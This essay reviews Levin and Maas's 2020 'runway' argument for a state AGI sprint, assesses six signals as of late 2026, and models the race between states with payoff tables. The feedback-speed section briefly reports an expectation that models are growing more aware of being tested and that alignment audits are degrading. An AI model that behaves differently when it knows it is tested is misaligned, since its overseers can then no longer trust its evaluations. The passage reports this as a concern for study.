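# John-Clark Levin on how to tell when a Manhattan Project for AGI becomes feasible

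## The 2020 argument: when state funding could bring AGI within reach

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least at human level in every cognitive domain. People who write about how it might arrive often cite the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb in about three years, because it is the best-known case of a government spending enormous sums to get a scientific result sooner. Spending on that scale achieves little while the science is immature, but once the science is ready, a government that notices first may gain a great deal by moving quickly and quietly. Outsiders would therefore like to know when a field has reached that point.

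In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas argued that AGI research may reach a stage at which the remaining problems are clear enough for a state to achieve AGI by funding work on them, and that researchers should work out in advance how to recognize that stage. Levin was at the University of Cambridge's Department of Politics and International Studies, and Maas was at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for International Law and Governance. They wrote the paper for the 1st International Workshop on Evaluating Progress in Artificial Intelligence, held with the 2020 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

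### Runway and surface area

Levin and Maas call that stage the runway: the period in which researchers have solved the main theoretical problems of AGI and a sprint project could finish the rest. A sprint project is a state effort to reach AGI, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon-landing program. As they loosely define it, the project would have 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects and would compress a path of a decade or more into about 3.5 years, as with the bomb, or at most eight, as with Apollo. Because computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than experimental physics, a government could spread the work over many sites or covertly support private companies instead of building a single secret laboratory.

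Whether a field is on the runway depends on the "surface area" of its central problem, a term they take from the alignment researcher Abram Demski. Surface area is the degree to which a problem can be divided into parts that many people, with a lot of funding, can work on at once. A problem with little surface area may need a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each dependent on the one before, and hiring another thousand PhDs does not make that series shorter.

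Levin and Maas think that if the US government had decided in 1932 to explore military uses of nuclear physics, and had spent 4% or even 40% of GDP on them, it would probably still not have had a working atomic bomb by 1935. Physicists did not discover fission until the end of 1938, so in 1932 nobody could have listed the necessary tasks, such as separating isotopes or designing the explosive lenses that squeeze a plutonium core evenly from all sides. Without that list, officials would not have known what to fund, but they did by 1942. By about the summer of that year, according to Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, physicists had worked out the essentials of fission theory, and the largest remaining obstacle was separating and enriching uranium.

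AGI research sits somewhere on the same continuum. The continuum runs from the period before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, when nobody had properly formulated the problem and funding was almost irrelevant, to a hypothetical point at which every scientific question has been answered and only hardware or data still has to be bought. The runway begins somewhere before that final point. Its start depends on the budget, because a problem that $80 billion a year would solve might remain unsolved at $8 billion.

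### What a sprint would cost

Levin and Maas argue that a government could have a strong reason to spend such sums because AGI might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. A machine with human-level understanding would keep the advantages computers already have, so one able to read English at a high-school level could memorize all of Wikipedia. It might also improve its own design repeatedly until it far surpassed its makers. The first state to own such a system could gain geopolitical dominance.

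Levin and Maas base their cost estimate on the two historical programs that combined a technological opening with this kind of strategic urgency, the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Each took about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year. The same share of a roughly $20 trillion economy is about $80 billion a year. Other large scientific and military projects cost much less per year. The last column of the table below shows $80 billion divided by the annual cost they give for each project.

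| Project | Annual cost | Duration | $80 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO (gravitational-wave observatory) | under $33 million | 19 years | over 2,400 |
| Human Genome Project | about $400 million | 13 years | 200 |
| Large Hadron Collider, construction | about $475 million | about 10 years | about 170 |
| ITER (fusion reactor), projected | just under $2 billion | 12 years | about 40 |
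| International Space Station | $11–15 billion | 10 years | 5 to 7 |
| F-35 fighter program, projected | about $16 billion | 60 years | 5 |

Although several countries shared the cost of the scientific projects, a single large company could have paid for LIGO, the collider or ITER. Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development at the time. None of them could plausibly have put $80 billion a year into one project, so Levin and Maas judged a sprint to be effectively beyond private means and open only to a handful of the wealthiest states. They cite an estimate of $12 million for the computing that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to show how far AI spending then was from that level. Eighty billion dollars would have paid for more than 6,600 such training runs.

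The $80 billion figure depends heavily on how one scales past spending. Levin and Maas took the 0.4% from Stine's (2009) report for the US Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which also adjusts the costs for inflation alone. On that basis, the Manhattan Project averaged $4 billion a year and Apollo $7 billion, in 2008 dollars. A company with a $10 billion research budget could have paid for an average year of either. Scaling by GDP makes sense as a measure of how heavy a burden a country will accept when it thinks the stakes are high enough, which is mostly what the argument needs. But it doesn't show what AGI would cost to build. So the claim that only states could afford a sprint amounts to saying that states could outspend companies if they chose to, and leaves open whether they would have to.

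Cost forecasts can also be badly wrong even when a project is on a real runway. Stine notes that the original estimate for the bomb was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946.

### Three scenarios

Levin and Maas saw three possibilities for where the field stood in 2020. In the first, a runway lies ahead but the field has not reached it. Recent progress would then not mean that larger versions of current systems will become generally intelligent, because some basic ingredients of human thought would still be undiscovered.

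In the second scenario, the field is already on the runway, whether or not anyone has noticed. This would be true if the scaling hypothesis is right, meaning that existing methods will yield AGI once developers supply enough computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-3 would then fall short of human performance mainly because it was too small, and some successor, "GPT-5 or GPT-12", would reach it. Theoretical difficulties might still arise, but a large number of well-paid computer scientists could be expected to solve them. In that case, the United States or China could overtake OpenAI by spending aggressively, and they had either missed the chance or begun in secret.

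The third possibility is that there is no runway. Capabilities improve at about the usual pace, and no clear plan ever appears. Then one cheap discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, turns existing hardware and software into AGI. Surface area never grows large enough for a huge budget to help.

Levin and Maas consider the third scenario unlikely because the closest precedents (the atomic bomb, the moon landing, LIGO, the genome, the collider) all took large-scale engineering. This is weak support, since a list of megaprojects includes only things achieved through megaprojects. It leaves out inventions such as the airplane, which two brothers built without one. Levin and Maas acknowledge that nobody could rule the scenario out in advance. They need to show only that a runway is likely enough to be worth studying, and that seems fair.

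They favored the first scenario over the second because of how informed people were behaving. Almost no leading laboratory or researcher described AGI as fully theorized or offered an engineering plan for it. Even OpenAI, most closely associated with scaling, had avoided strong public claims that its approach would lead to AGI. No AI laboratory had funding of even a few billion dollars a year, though a convincing case that AGI was within sprinting distance should have persuaded the large technology companies to provide it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI the year before was $1 billion, spread over several years. Governments showed no sign of having started a megaproject either, and in a field as open as AI, a secret one should at least have produced persistent rumors. They thought the simplest explanation was that all these people were right and the runway had not been reached.

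### Would anyone recognize a runway?

The inference works only if laboratories and governments would have acted differently on a runway. In an invented example, the probability that the field is on the runway starts at 50%, and everyone would hold back if it were not. If there is a 20% chance that they would also hold back on a runway, seeing them hold back lowers the probability of a runway to about 17%. If that chance is 80%, the probability falls only to 44%.

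History gives some reason to favor the higher figure. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which Levin and Maas cite, collected cases of inventors who misjudged their own field. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years off. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that even to experts, a breakthrough two years away feels much like one fifty years away, because in both cases they do not yet see how to do it. He picked these examples, so they don't show how often experts get it right. But they involve the people with the best information, whose judgment Levin and Maas rely on.

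A more direct challenge came from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, whose *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argued that Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's two AI laboratories, had the hardware, budgets and people to go well beyond GPT-3, but did not do it because they did not believe scaling would work. DeepMind expected to have to find the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly as one might reverse-engineer a brain, and Google Brain was too focused on near-term products. Gwern also asked how anyone could talk seriously of a military Manhattan Project when the US military did not let its developers use the standard machine-learning software. On this account, spending was low in 2020 because of a shared doubt about scaling, which could be mistaken.

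Later events fit Gwern's reading better, though not at first. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a July 2020 post on the LessWrong forum, predicted that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google within months. Nine months later its writer called the post "shrill" and said that persuading people with large budgets had turned out to be much harder than expected. According to a later comment in the thread, both Google laboratories had by then moved enormously toward scaling, with models such as Chinchilla and PaLM. They did so after watching GPT-3 succeed with a type of network that Google had invented, which suggests that their earlier restraint had more to do with a lack of conviction than with a missing piece of theory. This doesn't settle whether the field was on the runway in 2020, because that would require scaling to lead all the way to AGI, not just to better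 models.

The history of the atomic bomb also weakens the inference. Scientists began urging the US government to speed up atomic research in 1939, but by Stine's chronology President Roosevelt gave tentative approval only in January 1942. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner describes how people first dismissed the bomb as a remote possibility and how Washington acted once most of the scientists were persuaded. An observer in 1940 who reasoned from official inaction would have concluded that a bomb was a long way off. Gwern recounts that Scientific American told its readers that year not to worry, when the British project was already under way.

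Rumors are not a reliable sign of a secret project either. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of GDP while most of Congress knew nothing of it, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check for work they did not understand. Wartime made that kind of secrecy easier. The public budget showed nothing, but people did notice that certain physicists had stopped talking about fission, so specialists' behavior can reveal a secret project.

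Levin and Maas concede that all the relevant actors might be overlooking a runway, but they still call those actors' behavior a fairly strong signal. This seems too generous, because what companies and governments did in 2020 is good evidence that hardly anyone with money believed in a runway, but much weaker evidence about whether one existed.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Levin and Maas answer two objections to comparing AGI with the atomic bomb. The first, which they credit to the strategist Kenneth Payne, is that AI researchers publish openly, whereas the bomb's makers worked under coordinated secrecy. The second, for which they cite the historian Joseph D. Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina, is that the theory behind AGI is too immature.

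*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) described five differences. First, the Manhattan Project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics and needed little new physics, while nobody understands the principles behind intelligence, biological or artificial. Second, the bomb was a tightly constrained problem, and everyone on the project knew it was solved after the first explosion in New Mexico, but researchers do not agree on what would count as general intelligence even in animals. Third, the flight of scientists from Europe in the 1930s and then wartime conscription had put most of the relevant experts at the disposal of one employer, whereas AI talent is scattered among competing firms. Fourth, the project cost about $30 billion in present-day terms, and the paper doubted that a peacetime state would concentrate so much money on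 one technical goal. (Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, in 1993 when its cost had reached $12 billion.) Fifth, the Manhattan Project was driven by fear of a German bomb, and nothing in AI matched that fear.

Levin and Maas reply that the differences "need not remain true forever". This is a good reply to most of the list. A field would outgrow immature theory and a vague goal as it came onto the runway, so Martin and Halina in effect describe a field at the stage nuclear physics had reached in 1932, while Levin and Maas are asking about the stage it had reached by 1942. Fear and money could follow quickly if a government came to believe that a rival could sprint to AGI. Levin and Maas expect that belief to push states into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each starts early for fear that the other will.

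The reply is weaker on the scattering of expertise. A state can fund private laboratories without gathering their staff in one place, as Levin and Maas suggest, but the firms would still be competing with one another. Martin and Halina's point was that the Manhattan Project's experts were all working toward the same goal. They grant that the scattering of expertise could change too, and mention China's policy of fusing civilian and military research.

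Levin and Maas's argument that no secret project existed in 2020 relies on the field being too open to hide one, but in their answer to Payne they say that this openness may end. If it ended because a state had found the runway, the absence of rumors would no longer be evidence against a secret project when that evidence mattered most.

Martin and Halina did accept that AI researchers would probably have about as little say over the use of their work as the physicists who built the bomb. A group of those physicists at the University of Chicago had urged the military not to deploy it, without success. Martin and Halina preferred the electrical grid as an overall model for AI. The grid grew piecemeal, began in private hands and needed regulation before it could work at scale.

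### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The United States has already made one premature attempt. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. The historians Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the extra spending at $1 billion over the decade. The planners treated machine intelligence as one problem made of connected parts and drew it as a pyramid, with chip manufacturing at the base, then microelectronics, computer architecture and AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. The initiative never produced the intelligence it had promised, though the technologies had seemed ripe.

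The plan failed because of its software. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Gwern explains that the upper layers of DARPA's pyramid depended on expert systems, programs that reason from if-then rules that engineers write by hand after questioning specialists. MYCIN, an early medical system, had taken twenty person-years to reach 475 rules. DARPA was aiming for 30,000, which would have taken more than 1,200 person-years at MYCIN's pace, though it hoped to streamline the process. The fast computers arrived, but the expert systems did not scale, could not handle raw data such as images, and had no good way to use the extra power. The program did help establish parallel computing, and by one account a logistics planner it produced saved the military more during the first Gulf War than the entire initiative had cost.

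Levin and Maas discuss the episode only in a footnote, saying that DARPA misjudged its position and thought it was on the runway, but it deserves more space. DARPA had a list of sub-problems, a scheme for joining the solutions, and people working on all of them in parallel, so from outside the program would have looked much like a field with a large surface area. But the plan was wrong about one component on which the others depended. At roughly $100 million a year, the initiative was several hundred times smaller than the sprint Levin and Maas have in mind, so we can learn little from it about what that much money could do, and more about how convincing a mistaken roadmap can be.

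Levin and Maas answer that even if states attempt ten sprints and nine are premature, the tenth makes the scenario worth taking seriously. That is a sound reason to study the subject, but it fits less well with their proposal to use state behavior as one of six signals for detecting a runway. If nine in ten sprints are premature, an observer who saw a government begin one would be right to expect it to fail.

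### Reception

Levin and Maas posted the paper on 6 August 2020, and Underline (2020), a site for conference recordings, dates the talk 31 August. A user of the forecasting site Metaculus had already opened a question on the same subject on 20 July, Anthony (2020), *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, which has drawn 89 forecasters and an estimate of November 2027. Later proposals for a government AGI project therefore did not necessarily come from the paper, even where the reasoning is similar. Aschenbrenner describes a scientific consensus that prompts a government to act, much like the mechanism Levin and Maas described, but the resemblance alone does not show that he took it from them.

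## The six signals and how they read in late 2026

Nobody can measure surface area directly, so Levin and Maas proposed six signals that should change as it grows. They offered these as a rough first attempt for others to refine. The late 2026 readings below are not Levin's.

### Roadmapped sub-problems

A large budget helps only if officials can say what it should buy. The first signal is therefore a list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI, and a goal about as clear as exploding a bomb or landing on the moon.

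The goal is somewhat clearer than it was in 2020. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took ten broad abilities from research on human intelligence and scored models against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists nine constraints on the AI race, starting with a related problem: large language models may lose plasticity, the capacity to keep learning. Most of the other constraints are inputs such as chip factories, lithography machines, electricity and skilled labor, which is roughly what one would expect on a runway. But Ferguson was listing limits on the race, not steps to AGI, and his list isn't fully independent of Levin, whom he thanks for a point about hardware.

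OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the field's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, many of the missing abilities may arrive together as prediction improves, and nobody would need to divide the work on them among teams as DARPA did in the 1980s. But nobody can say in advance which abilities will arrive when, so his account is not a roadmap in Levin and Maas's sense.

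The missing list may also be unnecessary, because a good enough automated researcher could find the missing parts without it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes AI systems that have begun to automate the work of building their successors. The first signal, as Levin and Maas defined it, has not appeared. But we can now infer less from its absence than they supposed, because a company might reach AGI without a plan that an outsider would recognize.

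### The production function

A production function for AGI would be a measured relation between performance and inputs such as computing power and data. A government that had one could decide how much to spend on chips and how much on data without relying on breakthroughs.

Prediction is the best-measured part of this relation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that researchers average the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.7 to about 50%.

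*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which Levin and Maas cite, found that loss falls as a power of the inputs. When computing power C was used efficiently, loss was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, so ten times the computing power lowered it by about 11%. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2022) found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, so a planner who relied on the 2020 paper would have wasted a lot of money.

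In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on held-out material from its own codebase. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would take nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

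OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against the computing power used in training. Without that, outsiders can see the loss but not how much computing power it took to reach it.

Predicting ability from loss is harder still. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored lower than o1, at 137. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

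The best score on the public version of the index has risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, put the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 it reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was ahead of that trend. The trend can be extrapolated, but nobody has established what score would amount to AGI.

Which measure to use has become a practical dispute. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each step up. Pachocki had already suggested basing common limits partly on loss. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting "further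 transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be.

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. As oaoage summarizes them, loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can move the number by changing the training setup or the test format, and a cap would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token without making them better.

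Both companies probably have a good production function for pretraining, but neither has shown one for AGI, and they don't yet agree on what an AGI production function should measure.

### Capital intensiveness

A government can buy computing power more reliably than it can buy ideas, so a sprint project comes closer to being viable as progress depends more on hardware and software the government can pay for.

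US GDP is now somewhat over $30 trillion a year, so 0.4% of it, the share that the Manhattan Project and Apollo took at their peaks, would be about $125 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the capital spending that five companies plan for 2026. The last column of the table divides each figure by $125 billion.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Multiple of 0.4% of GDP |
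|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 1.8 |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 1.4 |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 1.2 |
| SpaceX (includes xAI) | up to $88 billion | 0.7 |
| Total | up to $828 billion | 6.6 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the first four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), their total for the year is nearly three times what it was two years ago.

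These budgets pay for data centers that serve customers as well as ones that train models, and some of the money has nothing to do with AI. But if even a tenth of the total went into making models more capable, that would be about $83 billion, slightly more than the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas thought only a handful of states could afford. Their claim that a sprint was effectively beyond private means has not held up.

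They were wrong to use corporate research budgets to estimate what companies could spend. A company can invest far more in equipment that earns money while the research goes on, whereas the Manhattan Project and Apollo had nothing to sell during their research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in early 2026. That revenue helps to pay for more computing power.

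The paper also defines a sprint more loosely, as 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. Ten times Meta's planned spending would be as much as $1.45 trillion a year, more than the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defense. Several companies can now afford 0.4% of GDP, but it is not clear that any state could outspend them tenfold.

High spending doesn't prove that capital drives progress, though. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers examined a recent acceleration at Anthropic and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. This makes capital and talent harder to separate, because a company that rents more chips to run AI researchers is buying both.

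### Parallelism

When there are several possible ways past an obstacle, teams can try them all at once, and one failure does not stop the project. OpenAI is a fair example. Mowshowitz reads the loss figures as showing that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all the progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. If OpenAI had had only one route, it might have stalled for most of that time.

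How much faster research goes when many more workers join it is less obvious. The most direct evidence comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, for which the company gave access to internal data and about 15 employees gave interviews. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative.

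Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' labor would have to increase for the pace of AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by improvements in method that get more out of each unit of compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and overall progress doubles, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labor × experimental compute). If experimental compute stays on its old path, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup in methods, a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress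 uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12.

The result is sensitive to the assumption of equal importance. If labor had an exponent of 0.7 rather than 0.5, speeding up discovery 2.5 times would require less than four times as much labor instead of six.

Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this by hiring any number of people, which supports Levin and Maas's doubts about adding researchers. A team ten times as large can work on more things at once, but a researcher who works ten times as fast also finishes sequential steps sooner. If Cotra is right, AI is reducing the time those steps take, so it can speed up work on a problem whose surface area is still fairly small. Levin and Maas did not allow for this because they assumed that theoretical work depended on scarce human talent.

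People at METR disagree about how large the gain can be. Thomas Kwa argues that faster coding does not speed up research in proportion if other work is the bottleneck. If researchers spent half their time coding and half on tasks that AI does not speed up, and every result needed both in fixed proportion, even instantaneous coding could at most double their output.

Mathematics provides a test with far larger numbers. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. If every agent ran throughout, they did about a century of continuous work. At least one very hard problem therefore had enough surface area for thousands of agents, although we can't tell from the result alone whether 1,000 would have done nearly as well. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster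 says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents rapidly exploited an idea that people had already found, which is close to how Levin and Maas imagined a runway.

### Feedback speed

The agents could move so quickly partly because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. A sprint spends money to save time, and it works best when researchers can quickly learn whether an idea works. Levin and Maas give the example of a system that needs lengthy training in the physical world, where the training time limits the project's speed whatever its budget.

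Software resembles mathematics here, since a program can be run against tests within seconds or minutes. Laboratory science is much slower. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

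AI research falls somewhere between the two. Developers can score a model automatically on coding or mathematics, but experiments need scarce computing power, and a full training run takes far longer than a software test. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the acceleration extends to messier work. That uncertainty matters a lot for AGI, which has to reach human level even in domains where a good answer takes years to recognize.

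Checking whether a model is safe may even be getting slower. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects the main methods for auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of being tested. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic has also decided to lengthen the cycle by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Levin and Maas considered technical limits on feedback but not voluntary delays.

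### Behavior of key actors

Outsiders cannot see most of what AI companies know, so Levin and Maas suggested watching what the companies do. If scientists at a leading laboratory admitted that they wouldn't know how to use a vastly larger budget, that would suggest a small surface area. If a laboratory suddenly sought and attracted far more money, that would suggest a large one.

By November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had warned in its registration filing with US regulators that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what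 it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

A securities filing is better evidence than an interview, because a company can face legal claims over false statements in it. But there are still reasons to exaggerate in a filing. Lawyers like to list every conceivable risk, and a company selling shares has little to lose if investors believe its technology is advancing very fast.

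The assumption that insiders know more than they publish looks right in Anthropic's case. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

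Some companies have also taken steps that are not on Levin and Maas's list. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures while acknowledging that they would help competitors. In a race, a six-week delay is a much bigger sacrifice than a call for limits, and a company that thought dangerous capabilities were decades away would have little reason to accept it. The delay is therefore some evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the pace of progress.

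Investors have been less confident. On 30 October the Nasdaq fell 2.9% and companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of concern over AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that four of the five companies in the table spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. The Nasdaq dropped another 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web. These falls are weak evidence about surface area, because shareholders mostly lack the private information that makes a laboratory's behavior worth watching, and they care whether the spending will earn a return, which it might not even if AGI arrived soon. Falling share prices matter more because they make it harder to raise the money for a sprint.

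### Weights, overlap and shared mistakes

Levin and Maas give no threshold for any signal and no rule for combining them. They defend this vagueness by arguing that fully concrete criteria would already show how close the runway was. That is reasonable for a first paper, but it lets people with the same evidence reach opposite conclusions. In late 2026, someone who thinks a roadmap is essential could still deny that the field is on the runway, while someone who cares most about capital and fast feedback could say it has been there for some time.

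The signals also overlap. A well-measured production function is much of the reason heavy investment in computing is worthwhile, and companies' actions reflect their own view of the other five signals. If each signal alone would double the odds of a runway, six independent signals would raise the probability from 50% to 98%, but only to 80% if they amounted to two independent facts.

Spending is the easiest signal to misread. A company that fears falling behind its competitors may build data centers without any private reason to think AGI is near. Shared enthusiasm could now be keeping budgets high, just as shared doubt about scaling helped keep them low in 2020. Levin and Maas don't explain how to distinguish spending driven by fear or enthusiasm from spending based on private knowledge.

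One way is to let outsiders see the private evidence, as METR did in its study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that the study's team had not expected substantial acceleration before they looked. This makes it harder to dismiss the company's claims as collective excitement, although the study covers only one company and mainly its progress on well-specified tasks.

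## Government AGI projects: proposals and objections since 2024

Levin and Maas worried less about companies than about what states would do once they believed there was a runway to AGI. In 2020, they thought a state had little to gain by abandoning cooperation on AI, because AGI was far off and the near-term prizes, such as better tools for cyberwarfare, were modest. But they expected governments to keep asking whether they could sprint to AGI for any amount of money. Once governments concluded that they could, the reasons to cooperate would mostly disappear.

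### Why a state might start early

They describe the resulting situation as a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sprinting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither sprinted. In a repeated game, a state might hold back for fear that its rival would punish it in the next round, but there is no next round if the first state to reach AGI gains lasting dominance.

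The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and state A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B sprints |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A sprints | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by sprinting and 3 by holding back. If B sprints, A gets 1 by sprinting and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both sprint and get 1 each instead of 3. Even if neither wants AGI for aggressive purposes, each only has to reason that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side", and it may then start before it is sure the runway exists.

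These numbers assume that the winner controls what it builds. Suppose instead that any sprint, by one state or both, carries a 10% chance that the developer loses control of the system, and that this leaves both states with −20. The expected payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B sprints |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 2.5 |
| A sprints | 2.5, −2 | −1.1, −1.1 |

Now a state should hold back if it expects its rival to do so. If it expects its rival to sprint, it should still sprint, because it faces the 10% risk either way. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it is more than about 64% confident that B will.

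The result also depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of losing control is below 8%, the original dilemma returns. If a two-sided race is more dangerous than a lone sprint, which is plausible because rushing could compromise safety, holding back may be best even against a rival who sprints. If a lone sprint carries a 10% risk, holding back becomes the better response once the risk in a race exceeds about 14%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks AGI is and how well it can see what the other is doing.

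### Two calls for an American project

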